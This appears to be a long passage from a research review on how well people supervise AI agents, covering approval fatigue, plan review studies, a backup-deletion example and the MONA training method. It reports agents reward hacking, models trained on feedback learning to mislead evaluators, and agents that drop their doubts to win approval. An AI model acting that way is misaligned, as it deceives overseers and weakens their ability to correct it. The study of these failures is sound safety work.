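In business forecasting, the value of human judgment seems to depend on how far ahead people are forecasting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a large retail experiment in which AI alone did best at short-term forecasts under high uncertainty, while people helped with longer-term forecasts in stable conditions. The paper also mentions a bakery where AI made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

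Forecasters who all consult the same AI may also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence, because each person consults the AI privately but may receive similar advice. If two engineers ask the same assistant about the migration plan and agree that it is safe, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Trying first, learning why and trying again

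In the clearest successes, people commit to an answer, find out what was wrong with it and practise again. A Go professional plays a match without help, reviews the mistakes with a program and then plays again. People in the spider's web experiment chose a click before the tutor corrected it, and then made many more clicks. AI seems to build skill when it is used this way, but few studies test these features separately.

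The best evidence that AI help can improve planning is for feedback on people's mistakes. In Callaway and colleagues' experiments, everyone made their own decisions and practised repeatedly, and only the feedback differed. Correcting how people had looked for information helped, but people who were told which move they should have made did no better on the same kind of problem than people who got no feedback.

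But even good corrections had little effect when people could easily ignore them. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues tested the delay and the highlighted click separately and together. People who received both scored 87.5 without help, compared with 75.8 for those who had practised without feedback. Those who had only the delay scored 77.7, and those who had only the highlighted click scored 71.8. Neither score differed reliably from the score without feedback. Many AI assistants explain their suggestions, but users can accept them without reading the explanation.

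The evidence for committing to an answer first is mixed. The twelve-week chess trial comes closest to testing this, because players without the answer button had to choose a move before learning whether it was the best one. They improved about twice as much as players with the button, but they also played more training games. Students with the guided maths tutor had to work out answers from hints, yet they learned no more than students with books.

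Two results suggest that people don't always benefit from forming their own answer before seeing the AI's. The support workers who followed the most suggestions seem to have learned the most, although the AI usually offered a reply before they had written their own. As Tsipursky suggests, they may have learned from seeing how customers reacted. Ming's least accurate forecasters were the ones who already had a guess when they consulted the AI. Forming an answer first probably helps only if people are willing to give it up.

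No study here varied only the amount of practice. The support workers did better during outages after three months than after one, as they would if repetition mattered, but they also had more time to learn in other ways.

All of this also depends on whether the AI can recognise a mistake. The Go program Crazy Stone was weaker than the best professionals when it came out in 2015, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in the professionals' play. The later programs could evaluate any position because the whole game was on the board, and the spider's tutor had the exact odds for every stop. An assistant reviewing the migration plan could give the engineer equally useful feedback only if it had the information that the invoice script still read the old tables.

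## What supervising an AI agent demands, and how well people do it

Supervising an agent involves several tasks, and a person can be good at some and poor at others. The engineer had to tell the tool what she wanted before she could judge the migration plan. During the week, she would also have to notice if the tool departed from the plan and decide whether to stop it, and at the end she would have to check the new database. If accepting AI suggestions weakens look-ahead, it will harm performance on some of these tasks much more than on others.

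### The tasks of an overseer

The automation researcher Thomas Sheridan described the supervisor of an autopilot or industrial robot as someone who plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this description fits people supervising AI coding agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers use an agent on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervise it. The diagrams overlapped with Sheridan's description, as expected, since the developers had seen it before drawing. They also included waiting, fixing code by hand, and writing down instructions to avoid repeating a correction. In online discussions, the researchers found some developers who put most of their effort into planning and others who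 had a second agent do part of the supervising.

To see where long-horizon judgment matters, it helps to divide supervision by the ability that each task requires. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce what it spends on storing data:

| Task | What the overseer has to work out | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What must the company still be able to do afterwards? | Domain knowledge and some look-ahead |
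| Judging the plan | Where will all the steps together leave the company? | Look-ahead and domain knowledge |
| Watching for drift | Is the agent still doing what she approved? | Attention |
| Deciding when to stop | Would stopping now do more harm than carrying on? | Look-ahead and domain knowledge |
| Checking the result | Is the bill lower, and do the files still open? | Domain knowledge and attention |

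The divisions are not strict. An overseer can spot a departure from the plan by comparing two lists, but she needs to think ahead to tell whether it matters. She can check the bill and open the files without thinking far ahead, unless the fault won't cause trouble until next year. Deciding when to stop is harder than it sounds because a half-finished change can be worse than a finished one or none at all.

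Domain knowledge seems to help a good deal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model rated each user's knowledge of the subject based on the session. Novices' sessions ended in success, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

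Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language an agent's script is written in, but catches an unusual case that the script gets wrong at the month-end close. Foreseeing that error would take both look-ahead and knowledge of how the books close, so the two abilities are hard to separate in practice.

The link between knowledge and success also comes partly from how the two were measured. The AI model rated both from the same transcript, and it counted a user who corrected the agent as more expert. Anthropic could not follow what happened after a session ended, so a design that passed its tests and failed a year later would count as a success. The figures are reasonable evidence about setting goals and checking results, but they offer little evidence about judging where a plan leads.

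### Four reasonable steps

Suppose the company keeps a year of nightly backups at its main site, and a second site holds a copy of each one. A manager tells the agent to cut storage costs, and the agent proposes four steps, each with a reason:

1. Move backups older than 30 days to a cheaper archive. Nobody needs old backups quickly.
2. Shorten the archive's retention period, the age at which a backup expires, from a year to 30 days. The company almost always restores files from the past week, and the second site has the older backups.
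3. Delete the expired copies. They only take up space.
4. Stop replication, the copying of backups to the second site, and close the storage there. It duplicates the main site.

Before the agent starts, the company has two copies of every backup from the past year. After the third step, it has one copy of the backups more than a month old, at the second site. After the fourth, it has no recoverable copy of them. Six weeks later, somebody discovers that a faulty update has been overwriting customers' addresses for two months, and every remaining backup contains the damage.

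Two of the agent's reasons depend on each other. The agent says the company can safely delete the old backups because the second site has copies, and can safely close the second site because the main site has the original backups. Both reasons are true when the agent writes the plan, but acting on either one makes the other false.

An overseer who approves one step at a time could easily miss this. When the agent asks to delete the expired backups, she can check the second site and find copies there. When it asks to close the second site, she has to remember the earlier deletion and realise that the second site now has the only copies. The backups are lost only if she approves both requests, so neither is wrong on its own. She could still catch the problem then by asking what the second site holds that exists nowhere else, but the agent's stated reason gives her no cause to ask.

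Reading the whole plan in advance doesn't help if she just judges the four steps in order. She has to work out what the company will have after the last step, including how old the oldest backup will be and whether anyone can restore it. Callaway and colleagues' computer tutor taught this strategy of checking the end first. The supervisor also has to ask whether each reason will still be true when the agent acts on it.

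The plan doesn't include how long the company can take to discover damaged data, which she needs to know. If it sometimes takes two months, a month of backups is too little, even if the steps fit together well. She might not know how long it takes, or might not think to ask. But she can at least find the last point at which the company can undo everything, just before the fourth step, and tell the agent to wait there for her approval.

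### Two hundred approvals or three reviews

Suppose the agent needs 200 actions to carry out this plan. If the overseer takes 10 seconds to approve each one, she will spend about 33 minutes on approvals. In about the same time, she could do three 10-minute reviews, one before the agent starts, one before it closes the second site and one at the end.

In ten seconds, she can notice that a command deletes the wrong folder, but she can't work out how that deletion combines with the other 199 actions, and she would have to start again with every request. If she spends ten minutes reviewing the plan, she can list every copy that will remain. But she would miss a command with the wrong folder in it, because "delete the expired copies" looks the same either way. The better use of half an hour depends on whether the agent is more likely to make mistakes in single commands or to plan badly.

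It also depends on whether people use the ten seconds. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve the same share, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

In a more revealing test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

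If a dangerous command is equally likely to come anywhere among 200 requests, and people refuse 17% of them in the first 50 and 5% after that, the overseer would catch

0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8%

of them. This is a rough figure, and it may be too pessimistic. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas someone responsible for a company's backups might look harder. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic published the results to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and an overseer who misses those is unlikely to notice that a harmless-looking one completes a harmful plan.

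Mitchell and colleagues call the decline in attention "approval fatigue". They argue that at each request an overseer has to judge the action as an expert would, keep track of the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. She often has to do this alongside her own work, and people don't switch easily from quick, habitual decisions to careful ones in the middle of a task. Better-designed requests might hold her attention longer, but many users now avoid them altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start with permission checks turned off.

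Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions, so they evidently read at least some of the plans. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different feature or has changed her mind, and Anthropic does not report whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones.

### How well people judge an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared involving people in an agent's plan with involving them in its actions. After exclusions, the analysis covered 248 of the 347 people recruited online to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those in current agents. It wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both,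 and some could do neither. Three of the tasks came with sound plans and three with flawed ones.

Before the agent acted, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. Those who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about 87% of the time. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate. Across all six tasks, each of the four groups judged the plans correctly about half the time.

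Part of this poor result comes from the scoring, which counted trust in a flawed plan as a mistake even if the agent went on to succeed. Working alone, the agent handled the credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so most people who trusted that plan had reason to. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, and the 81% of people who trusted it were scored as judging well. But the agent then usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time when working alone.

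These were the percentages of correct outcomes:

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Could edit the plan | Could correct actions | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Booking flights | Sound | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
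| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless somebody split the step in advance. Correcting its actions later did not help, because by then nobody could add a step. On the trip to Japan, the mistake came after the planning stage, so only people who could correct the agent's actions had a chance to fix it. Most people missed both problems even when they could have fixed them.

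The plans for setting alarms were sound, but people who could edit them made them worse on average, and the agent then succeeded less often. In their paper, He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the agent's actions helps more consistently than involving them in its plan. The evidence for this is thin, because correcting actions clearly improved the outcome only in the Japan trip task, and the overall averages did not differ reliably.

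The experiment gives reason not to rely on either kind of oversight alone. It is weaker evidence about long-term judgment, because each task needed only a few actions and mistakes took effect at once. The participants also had no special knowledge of the tasks and earned only five pence for each good plan or correct result.

### When developers take the plan as a record

Experienced developers know more about their work than these participants did, but they have their own reasons for trusting plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it and divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately.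 When discussion did not produce the right plan, one developer wrote the most important part of the code by hand and gave it to the agent.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they reviewed the code afterwards, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and took a plan that looked good as a sign that the code was good. Some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

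These shortcuts save time but leave drift unnoticed. One of the developers who relied on the plan when reviewing had learned from experience that an agent can make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project.

The backup plan could go wrong in this way even after a good review. Suppose the overseer spots the problem and has the agent add a rule to keep one backup from each month. If the archive does not support that rule, the agent may continue without applying it. Anyone who later reads the plan will believe the monthly backups exist unless they check the archive.

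Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers saw little need to watch their agents because they gave them small, simple jobs that finished quickly. Small jobs are easier to check, but the overseer then has to work out how the pieces combine. For example, each of the storage agent's four steps would pass a test on its own.

The developers also found the finished code hard to review because they had not written it. Similarly, the pilots who read a computed route missed things that pilots who built a route had noticed. One developer spent a long time trying to understand an agent's code just to make a small change, such as resizing the text. Each time a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so the developer had to start the review again.

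Developers supervised the agent more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of serious work, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The interviews show how these developers divided their attention, but not how many mistakes they missed.

### Checking what the agent did

An overseer can read a record of the agent's actions instead of relying on the plan. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of people who did this with an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

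In the first study, people could see the agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots, and they could change the plan or take over the browser. Together, the person and the agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna recipes in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

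The agent took sensible steps in the aquarium task, but in one of them it assumed an incorrect figure. Participants also complained that the record was long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to after doing something else.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist.

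People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this reasoning, because it shows whether the approach makes sense but not whether each step worked. The checklist directs attention to what the answer has to satisfy, as an overseer does when she starts with the backups that will remain. However, each summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were. People also spent almost nine minutes per answer with the checklist and about six and a half with either of the other summaries.

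The third study tested a new display that linked a checklist and a list of assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of wrong answers caught follow from the published averages:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
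| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct verdicts out of 48. Both came from people rejecting fewer right answers. With the new display, people caught no more errors, but they found the ones they did catch about 40 seconds sooner.

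The change in confidence may matter more. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led them to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, the two groups were about equally sure, possibly because the checklist followed the agent's own account and showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, so the size of the change is uncertain.

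People in this study missed nearly half of the errors, even though they had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. They were checking existing facts, which requires little foresight. An overseer reviewing the backup plan cannot look up whether the company will need a three-month-old backup, though she should know far more about her company than these participants knew about the questions they were given.

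### Complacency or better-placed attention?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of the company's coding agent approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rise with experience from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users have stopped checking every action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in.

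There is a good case for no longer approving each command. If people catch only a small share of the dangerous ones that way, they lose little protection by stopping and can spend the time on the plan instead. Someone who interrupts an agent must also be paying some attention to it. In the backup example, a good overseer could reasonably let the agent move files unsupervised and return before it closes the second site.

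But interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they turn off approvals, they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time for something to go wrong. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

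Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% also applies to experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns (0.32 × 9%).

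Counting interventions can also mislead in the other direction. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been supervising less carefully or may have had less to correct.

The agent also affects when people step in. On complex tasks, it stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it most commonly stops to offer a choice between approaches. This helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty. The storage agent would have no reason to stop and ask, because it has a plausible justification for every step.

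The tasks that most need look-ahead seem to get less human involvement. In software that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This may be unavoidable, since nobody can approve every step of a very long task. Some companies may also review the work later in ways Anthropic can't observe. Less involvement would be reasonable if the overseers of complex tasks spent more time on the plan, but the figures don't measure whether they did.

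Researchers could test the two explanations by giving new and experienced users the same agent and planting an obviously dangerous command in some runs and a plan like the storage agent's in others. If experienced users have moved their attention to where it matters, they should catch more of the bad plans than new users do, even if they miss as many of the commands. If they have become complacent, they should miss more of both. Anthropic's test with paid testers covered only single commands, and nobody appears to have run a similar test with plans whose harm comes later. For now, there is good reason to think that experienced users lose little by no longer approving each step, but much less reason to think that they have become better at judging plans.

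## Whether weaker judgment would make oversight worse over time

An overseer who judges plans badly lets some bad plans through. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this harm could grow, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate later agents. Agents that learned from careless approvals might produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny, and overseers would then have even less reason to look closely.

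### From careless approvals to agents that invite them

The argument has four steps:

1. People who rely on AI agents become worse at the judgment that oversight needs, partly from lack of practice and partly from fatigue.
2. Overseers in this state approve things they should question, for example because the explanation reads fluently.
3. Developers treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train it accordingly.
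4. The agent learns to produce confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that people can skim. These weaken the overseer's judgment further.

Suppose the storage agent can describe its plan in two ways. In the long version, it lists the backups that will remain after each step and says it doesn't know how long damaged data can go unnoticed. In the short version, it says that the plan removes duplicate copies and cuts the bill by 60%. A tired overseer approves the short version at once but sends back the long one with a question about the damaged data. If training rewards approvals, it favours the short version and so unintentionally encourages the agent to leave out its doubts.

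Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and nobody appears to have observed all of it in one place. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

Randomised trials support the claim that relying on AI weakens skills related to oversight. People who had used a chatbot for fractions solved fewer problems without it, and chess players with an answer button improved less. None of these trials measured how well people oversee an agent, and Liu and colleagues warn against generalising their results to all tasks.

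The evidence that weaker overseers approve more mixes the effects of fatigue and low skill. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which looks like fatigue. In the coding-agent study with planted defects, less skilled programmers caught fewer of them, but nobody knows whether AI use had made them less skilled. A tired overseer recovers overnight, while one who has lost skill needs practice. But approvals given while tired may stay in the training data, so fatigue alone could make oversight worse over time.

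Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues don't show how much weight any developer gives to approvals of an agent's plans. They also note that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI systems. They see this shift as a loss because it gives people less chance to correct a model, but it would also weaken a loop that depends on human approvals.

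Direct evidence shows that training on people's reactions can reward the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators. Neither finding depended on the evaluators having lost any skill.

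A hurried overseer has particular trouble with work that looks better than it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published later. Experts who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The comparison doesn't show that training on approvals caused the gap.

Replacing tired people with AI graders may not remove the incentive either. One commentator, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives his impression of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that it seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wants.

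Even if all four steps are real, oversight need not keep getting worse without limit. Suppose that overseers' loss of judgment lowers the share of flawed plans they catch by 10 percentage points, and that training on their approvals then lowers it by another 3. If each further round has 30% of the effect of the one before, the total fall is

10 + 3 + 0.9 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14 points.

With these invented numbers, the loop makes the harm about 40% larger, and then the harm levels off. It would keep growing without limit only if each round did at least as much damage as the last. No study has estimated the real numbers.

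### Training an agent on an overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way of training agents that relies on an overseer's foresight. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high ones. Ordinary training also credits an action with later rewards, so an agent can learn a long sequence of actions that no person understands. Sometimes the sequence earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

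Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The storage plan has the same structure, because the company loses its old backups only if the overseer approves both the deletion and the closure of the second site.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what the agent gets credit for:

ordinary training: reward now + rewards that follow later

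MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step actually leads to.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 point for valid tests, whether they are thorough or trivial. Its program will pass all the trivial tests, earning another 1 point, but only some of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary training counts both steps, so it favours trivial tests, which earn 1 + 1 = 2 points in total, over thorough ones, which earn 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. With MONA, the points for the program don't count towards the reward for the tests. If the overseer sees that thorough tests will be more useful and adds 0.2 for them, they earn 1.2 points while trivial tests earn 1, and the agent learns to write thorough tests.

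Under MONA, the agent's foresight is only as good as the overseer's. If her judgment has weakened and she can't tell which tests will be more useful, both choices earn 1 point, and training doesn't favor either. If she also finds short tests pleasant to read and adds 0.1 points for them, MONA trains the agent to write trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. Its training scores were high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, its training scores were lower, but its programs did better on those tests. The evaluator, another language model, ignored how thorough the tests were, so this resembles the case where the overseer can't tell the difference. MONA still helped because the agent gained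 nothing by making its later work easier.

The researchers varied the quality of the foresight in a simple game by adding random errors to perfect estimates of each move's future value. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. It behaved as intended more reliably when the estimates were better. Even with large errors, it could do well without cheating if the researchers let it plan a suitable number of moves ahead.

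That is encouraging, but random errors don't imitate weak human judgment well, because they partly cancel out, whereas an overseer who likes short plans makes the same mistake every time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect estimates in this game with ones learned by a computer model. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect estimates. The low figure may mostly reflect too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million.

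Training with MONA removes only an agent's incentive to set up tricks that would be rewarded later. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the agent still has a reason to make its current step look good to the overseer. They therefore advise developers to choose steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. An overseer who can no longer judge a whole database migration plan might still judge one table at a time, but then nobody is rewarding the agent for a good overall plan.

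Weaker foresight among overseers would also make the agents less capable. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, top players first thought one of its moves was a blunder and later called it brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced that move, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation for future systems that are far more capable than people, but they don't recommend the method for current ones.

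MONA also suggests how developers could interrupt the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The people who approve the agent's steps during training can be different from the people who use it every day. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could put far more effort into this approval, up to commissioning a whole research project to judge a step. A developer could pay a small group of experts who keep practising, and leave the engineer's hurried approvals out of the training data. She would still miss flawed plans at her own company, but her approvals would not train the next agent to write them.

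Those experts would not need to know how to produce the plans themselves, since Farquhar and colleagues expect judging a plan to be easier than making one and carrying it out. That is probably true in general. But the pilots who read a computed route overlooked a danger that others found by building a route themselves, and the people supervising an agent on everyday tasks trusted most of its flawed plans. Even if judging takes less skill than planning, people who have only judged plans for years may not have enough skill to do it.

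### How far might skill fall?

A simple model can show when a loss of skill would matter more than an improvement in the agents. It is only an illustration, and no study supplies its numbers. Let S be an overseer's skill, from 0 to 1, and let u be the share of her work that she does without AI. Each month,

change in S = g × u × (1 − S) − d × (1 − u) × S

Practice closes part of the gap between her skill and the maximum, at a rate g. Disuse removes part of the skill she has, at a rate d. Suppose that g is 0.10 and d is 0.05, and that she does half of her work unaided. If her skill is 0.60, she gains 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.020 in a month and loses 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.015, so she improves slightly. Her skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, at

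S = gu / (gu + d(1 − u))

If she does half of her work unaided (u = 0.5), this is 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.025), or about 0.67. If she does a tenth of it unaided (u = 0.1), it is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.045), or about 0.18.

Suppose S is also the share of flawed plans that she catches. The table shows how many she would miss out of 1,000 plans:

| Work done unaided | Skill settles at | Flawed plans | Flawed plans missed |
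|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 50 | 17 |
| A tenth, same agent | 0.18 | 50 | 41 |
| A tenth, better agent | 0.18 | 10 | 8 |

With the same agent, her loss of skill more than doubles the number of flawed plans that get through. But if only 1% of the agent's plans are now flawed instead of 5%, she misses about half as many as before, and total harm rises only if each missed flaw does more than about twice as much harm as it used to. At a flaw rate of about 2%, she would miss as many flawed plans as before.

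Weaker judgment might well do just as much harm when AI agents improve. Companies give better agents longer and more important jobs, and the flaws that remain may be the ones that take longest to appear. A better agent might stop deleting the wrong folder but still overlook an invoice script. Or it might make only minor mistakes. To find out, a study would need to record how much harm the missed flaws do as well as how many there are.

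A company that cuts back on unaided work because it expects a better agent also risks missing more flawed plans before that agent arrives. If the engineer goes from doing half of her work unaided to doing a tenth, her skill falls to about 0.43 after a year. If the agent has not improved by then, she misses about 28 flawed plans per 1,000 instead of 17.

In the model, skill falls to a lower level and stays there. It keeps falling only if people keep doing less of the work themselves, as the accountants did when they came to trust their software. If the engineer stopped working unaided altogether, she would lose half her remaining skill in a little over a year. Mitchell and colleagues' argument about overseers who keep getting worse therefore depends on how much people choose to delegate as well as how fast skills fade.

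In the model, skill is a single quantity that fades equally fast in everyone. The studies of pilots give reason to doubt both assumptions. The model also excludes any practice gained from supervising and any help the overseer might have in reviewing plans.

### Could people adapt?

People learned roughly how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider this objection and give three replies.

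They say the comparison with search engines understates the change. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she is supposed to authorise, so she has to keep track of a long plan as it runs. This is their best reply because it explains why learning to handle the earlier tools might not prepare people for agents.

They also cite users who report that their thinking has got worse, and early evidence of weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is much less persuasive, because self-reports are a poor guide to lost skill and Liu and colleagues list the essay study among those limited by small samples. Even if the effects are real, this evidence can't show whether they would last once people were used to the tool.

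Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them invent software tools or misreport the ones they used. An overseer who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next. But faster progress can mean fewer mistakes, and in the illustrative model, a large enough improvement in the agent outweighs the overseer's loss of skill.

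Anthropic's experienced users stop approving each action and interrupt more often, which may mean they are already adapting. But people adapt well when they find out about their mistakes, and overseers seldom find out about flaws that take a year to appear. Adaptation is therefore least likely to help with long-term judgment.

### Does judgment in one field depend on practice in another?

Losing skill at one kind of work may not affect a person's judgment in other areas. An engineer who lets AI write all her code might judge a hiring plan as well as ever. If skills are this separate, AI use would not weaken general judgment, and much of the public worry would be exaggerated.

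That would not help her judge the migration plan, though. People usually supervise agents in the same field where they use AI suggestions, because employers choose overseers who know the work. The narrower a skill is, the more an overseer needs practice in the exact field she supervises, which is where she has handed the most work to AI.

Even within a field, choosing the next line of code and judging a week-long plan may draw on different abilities. If so, she could stop writing code and keep her judgment of plans. The 747 pilots kept most of their skill at steering but struggled to navigate, so one skill in a job can weaken more than another. But judging a migration also requires knowing what the code does, and she may have learned that by writing it.

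No study here tests whether losing practice in one field weakens judgment in another. Liu and colleagues tested people only on the kind of problem they had just practised. Researchers could test for a wider effect by having people do fractions with AI and then giving them reading questions without it.

Habits may carry over to other tasks more easily than skills do. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they give up sooner when they have to work something out. That expectation isn't specific to fractions. If it carried over, someone who used AI only for email might become less patient with a migration plan. But the evidence for reduced persistence was mixed even within the same task, so a general loss of patience is only a reasonable hypothesis.

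Experts' confidence may also extend beyond their skill. Mitchell and colleagues say that experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their field, and give the example of an experienced developer using an agent in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a developer can find the code plausible without knowing the language well enough to notice what is wrong with it. This may become more common if agents let companies have one person supervise work in several fields.

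### Is supervising itself practice?

An overseer who reads fifty plans a week may learn more about plans than somebody who writes one a month. The illustrative model can include this. Suppose that an hour of supervising gives a fraction k of the practice that an hour of unaided work does. The share of her time that counts as practice is then

u + k(1 − u)

If the engineer does a tenth of her work unaided and k is 0.3, this comes to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37. Her skill settles at about 0.54 instead of 0.18, and she misses about 5 of the better agent's 10 flawed plans instead of 8. If k is only 0.1, her skill settles at about 0.32. A modest amount of practice from supervising would therefore make a large difference. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about the size of k.

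Bainbridge would have expected k to be low, since she thought operators learn by acting and seeing the results. Evidence from the pilots who followed along while the computer navigated suggests that k depends on what the overseer does. An overseer who works out what a plan will lead to before reading the agent's explanation practises much of what planning requires, but she practises very little if she only reads the explanation and agrees with it.

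In the study of planted defects in AI-written code, people with more experience of coding agents didn't catch more defects. This is a small reason to doubt that supervising AI improves people's ability to spot its mistakes. But the study was small, and people may learn different things from reviewing short programs than from reviewing plans.

### Could AI reviewers take over?

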